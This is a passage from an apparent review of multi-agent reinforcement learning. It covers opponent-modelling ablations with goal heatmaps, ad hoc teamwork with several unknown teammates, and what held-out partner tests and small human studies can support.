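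With three-step training, both agents learned well, and blanking the heatmap removed the whole lead in five of six cases. The lead therefore came from using the inferred goal during play. The ego agent relied on the heatmap more when it could see less. Against the training opponent, blanking the heatmap left it 1.10 items worse off when it could see two cells and 0.48 worse off when it could see five.

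With one-step training, the agent with the opponent model kept much of its lead over the baseline when the heatmap was blanked. The baseline often learned badly under this training. One of its runs on the sparse map collapsed completely, and its three runs with longer sight ended at 37% to 46% of an equal share of the food. The agent with the opponent model never collapsed, so most of its lead here came from more stable training, a benefit that remains without the heatmap.

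Against the tracker, the ego agent's lead nearly disappeared when the baseline had trained well. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that the tracker's target depends on the ego agent's own position, which the ego agent already knows, whereas a forager's target is a fact about the map that the ego agent can't see directly. The tracker gives up about 2.2 items of its own for each item it deprives the ego agent of. With one-step training, the ego agent kept a clear lead even against the tracker, because the baseline had learned so poorly.

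On the dense map, the opponent model made little difference once the baseline had trained well, because losing one item matters less when another is nearby. On the sparse map, part of the ego agent's lead over the baseline also came from the baseline's lack of information. When both agents received a map of estimated positions, this lead in games against the training opponent fell from 0.96 to 0.04 when agents could see five cells, averaged over both kinds of training. When they could see two cells, it fell only from 0.90 to 0.60.

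The study used only three training runs per condition, and the figures for one-step training with two-cell sight exclude the baseline's collapsed run. Blanking the heatmap is also a crude test. The network was never trained on a heatmap of zeros, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Training a second agent with meaningless heatmaps, as in the poker experiments with random vectors, would be a cleaner comparison. The heatmap also summarises past observations that the baseline never receives, so the training benefit may come from that history and have little to do with the opponent's goals.

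### Teams with several unknown members

Most of these experiments involve one ego agent and one partner. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) deals with teams in which the designer controls some members, and the number and behaviour of the others can vary. Its method, POAM, uses an encoder much like LIAM's to produce an embedding of each controlled member's teammates, which is given to that member's policy. In pursuit tasks and the strategy game StarCraft II, POAM earned higher returns than the baselines and generalised better to teammates outside its training set.

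Larger teams make testing harder because there are more combinations of teammates to cover. With three teammates of unknown type and five possible types, there are 35 possible line-ups. An ego agent may do well with each type separately and still fail when two of them interfere with each other, so a test should include combinations, as well as individual partners, that were held out of training.

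### What a held-out test supports

A held-out test estimates performance with partners drawn in the same way as the test partners. If a designer trains 20 self-play agents, uses 15 as training partners and keeps 5 for testing, a good result supports a claim about other self-play agents produced the same way. If that procedure never produces tomato cooks, the test does not measure performance with them. Using several sources of partners, as Wang and colleagues did, extends the claim only to partners drawn from that mixture of sources.

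The number of partners also limits the claim. Playing 64 games with each of 12 partners gives 768 games but only 12 samples of how partners behave. A rare habit that causes the ego agent to fail may not appear among them, and if it does, the average can hide it, so scores are worth reporting for each partner.

The same reasoning applies to human partners. The participants in the studies of Fictitious Co-Play, GAMMA and CECP all came from one recruitment website and played short games of Overcooked. The results are good evidence about similar players meeting an agent for the first time, but much weaker evidence about a worker who shares a bench with the same robot for months.
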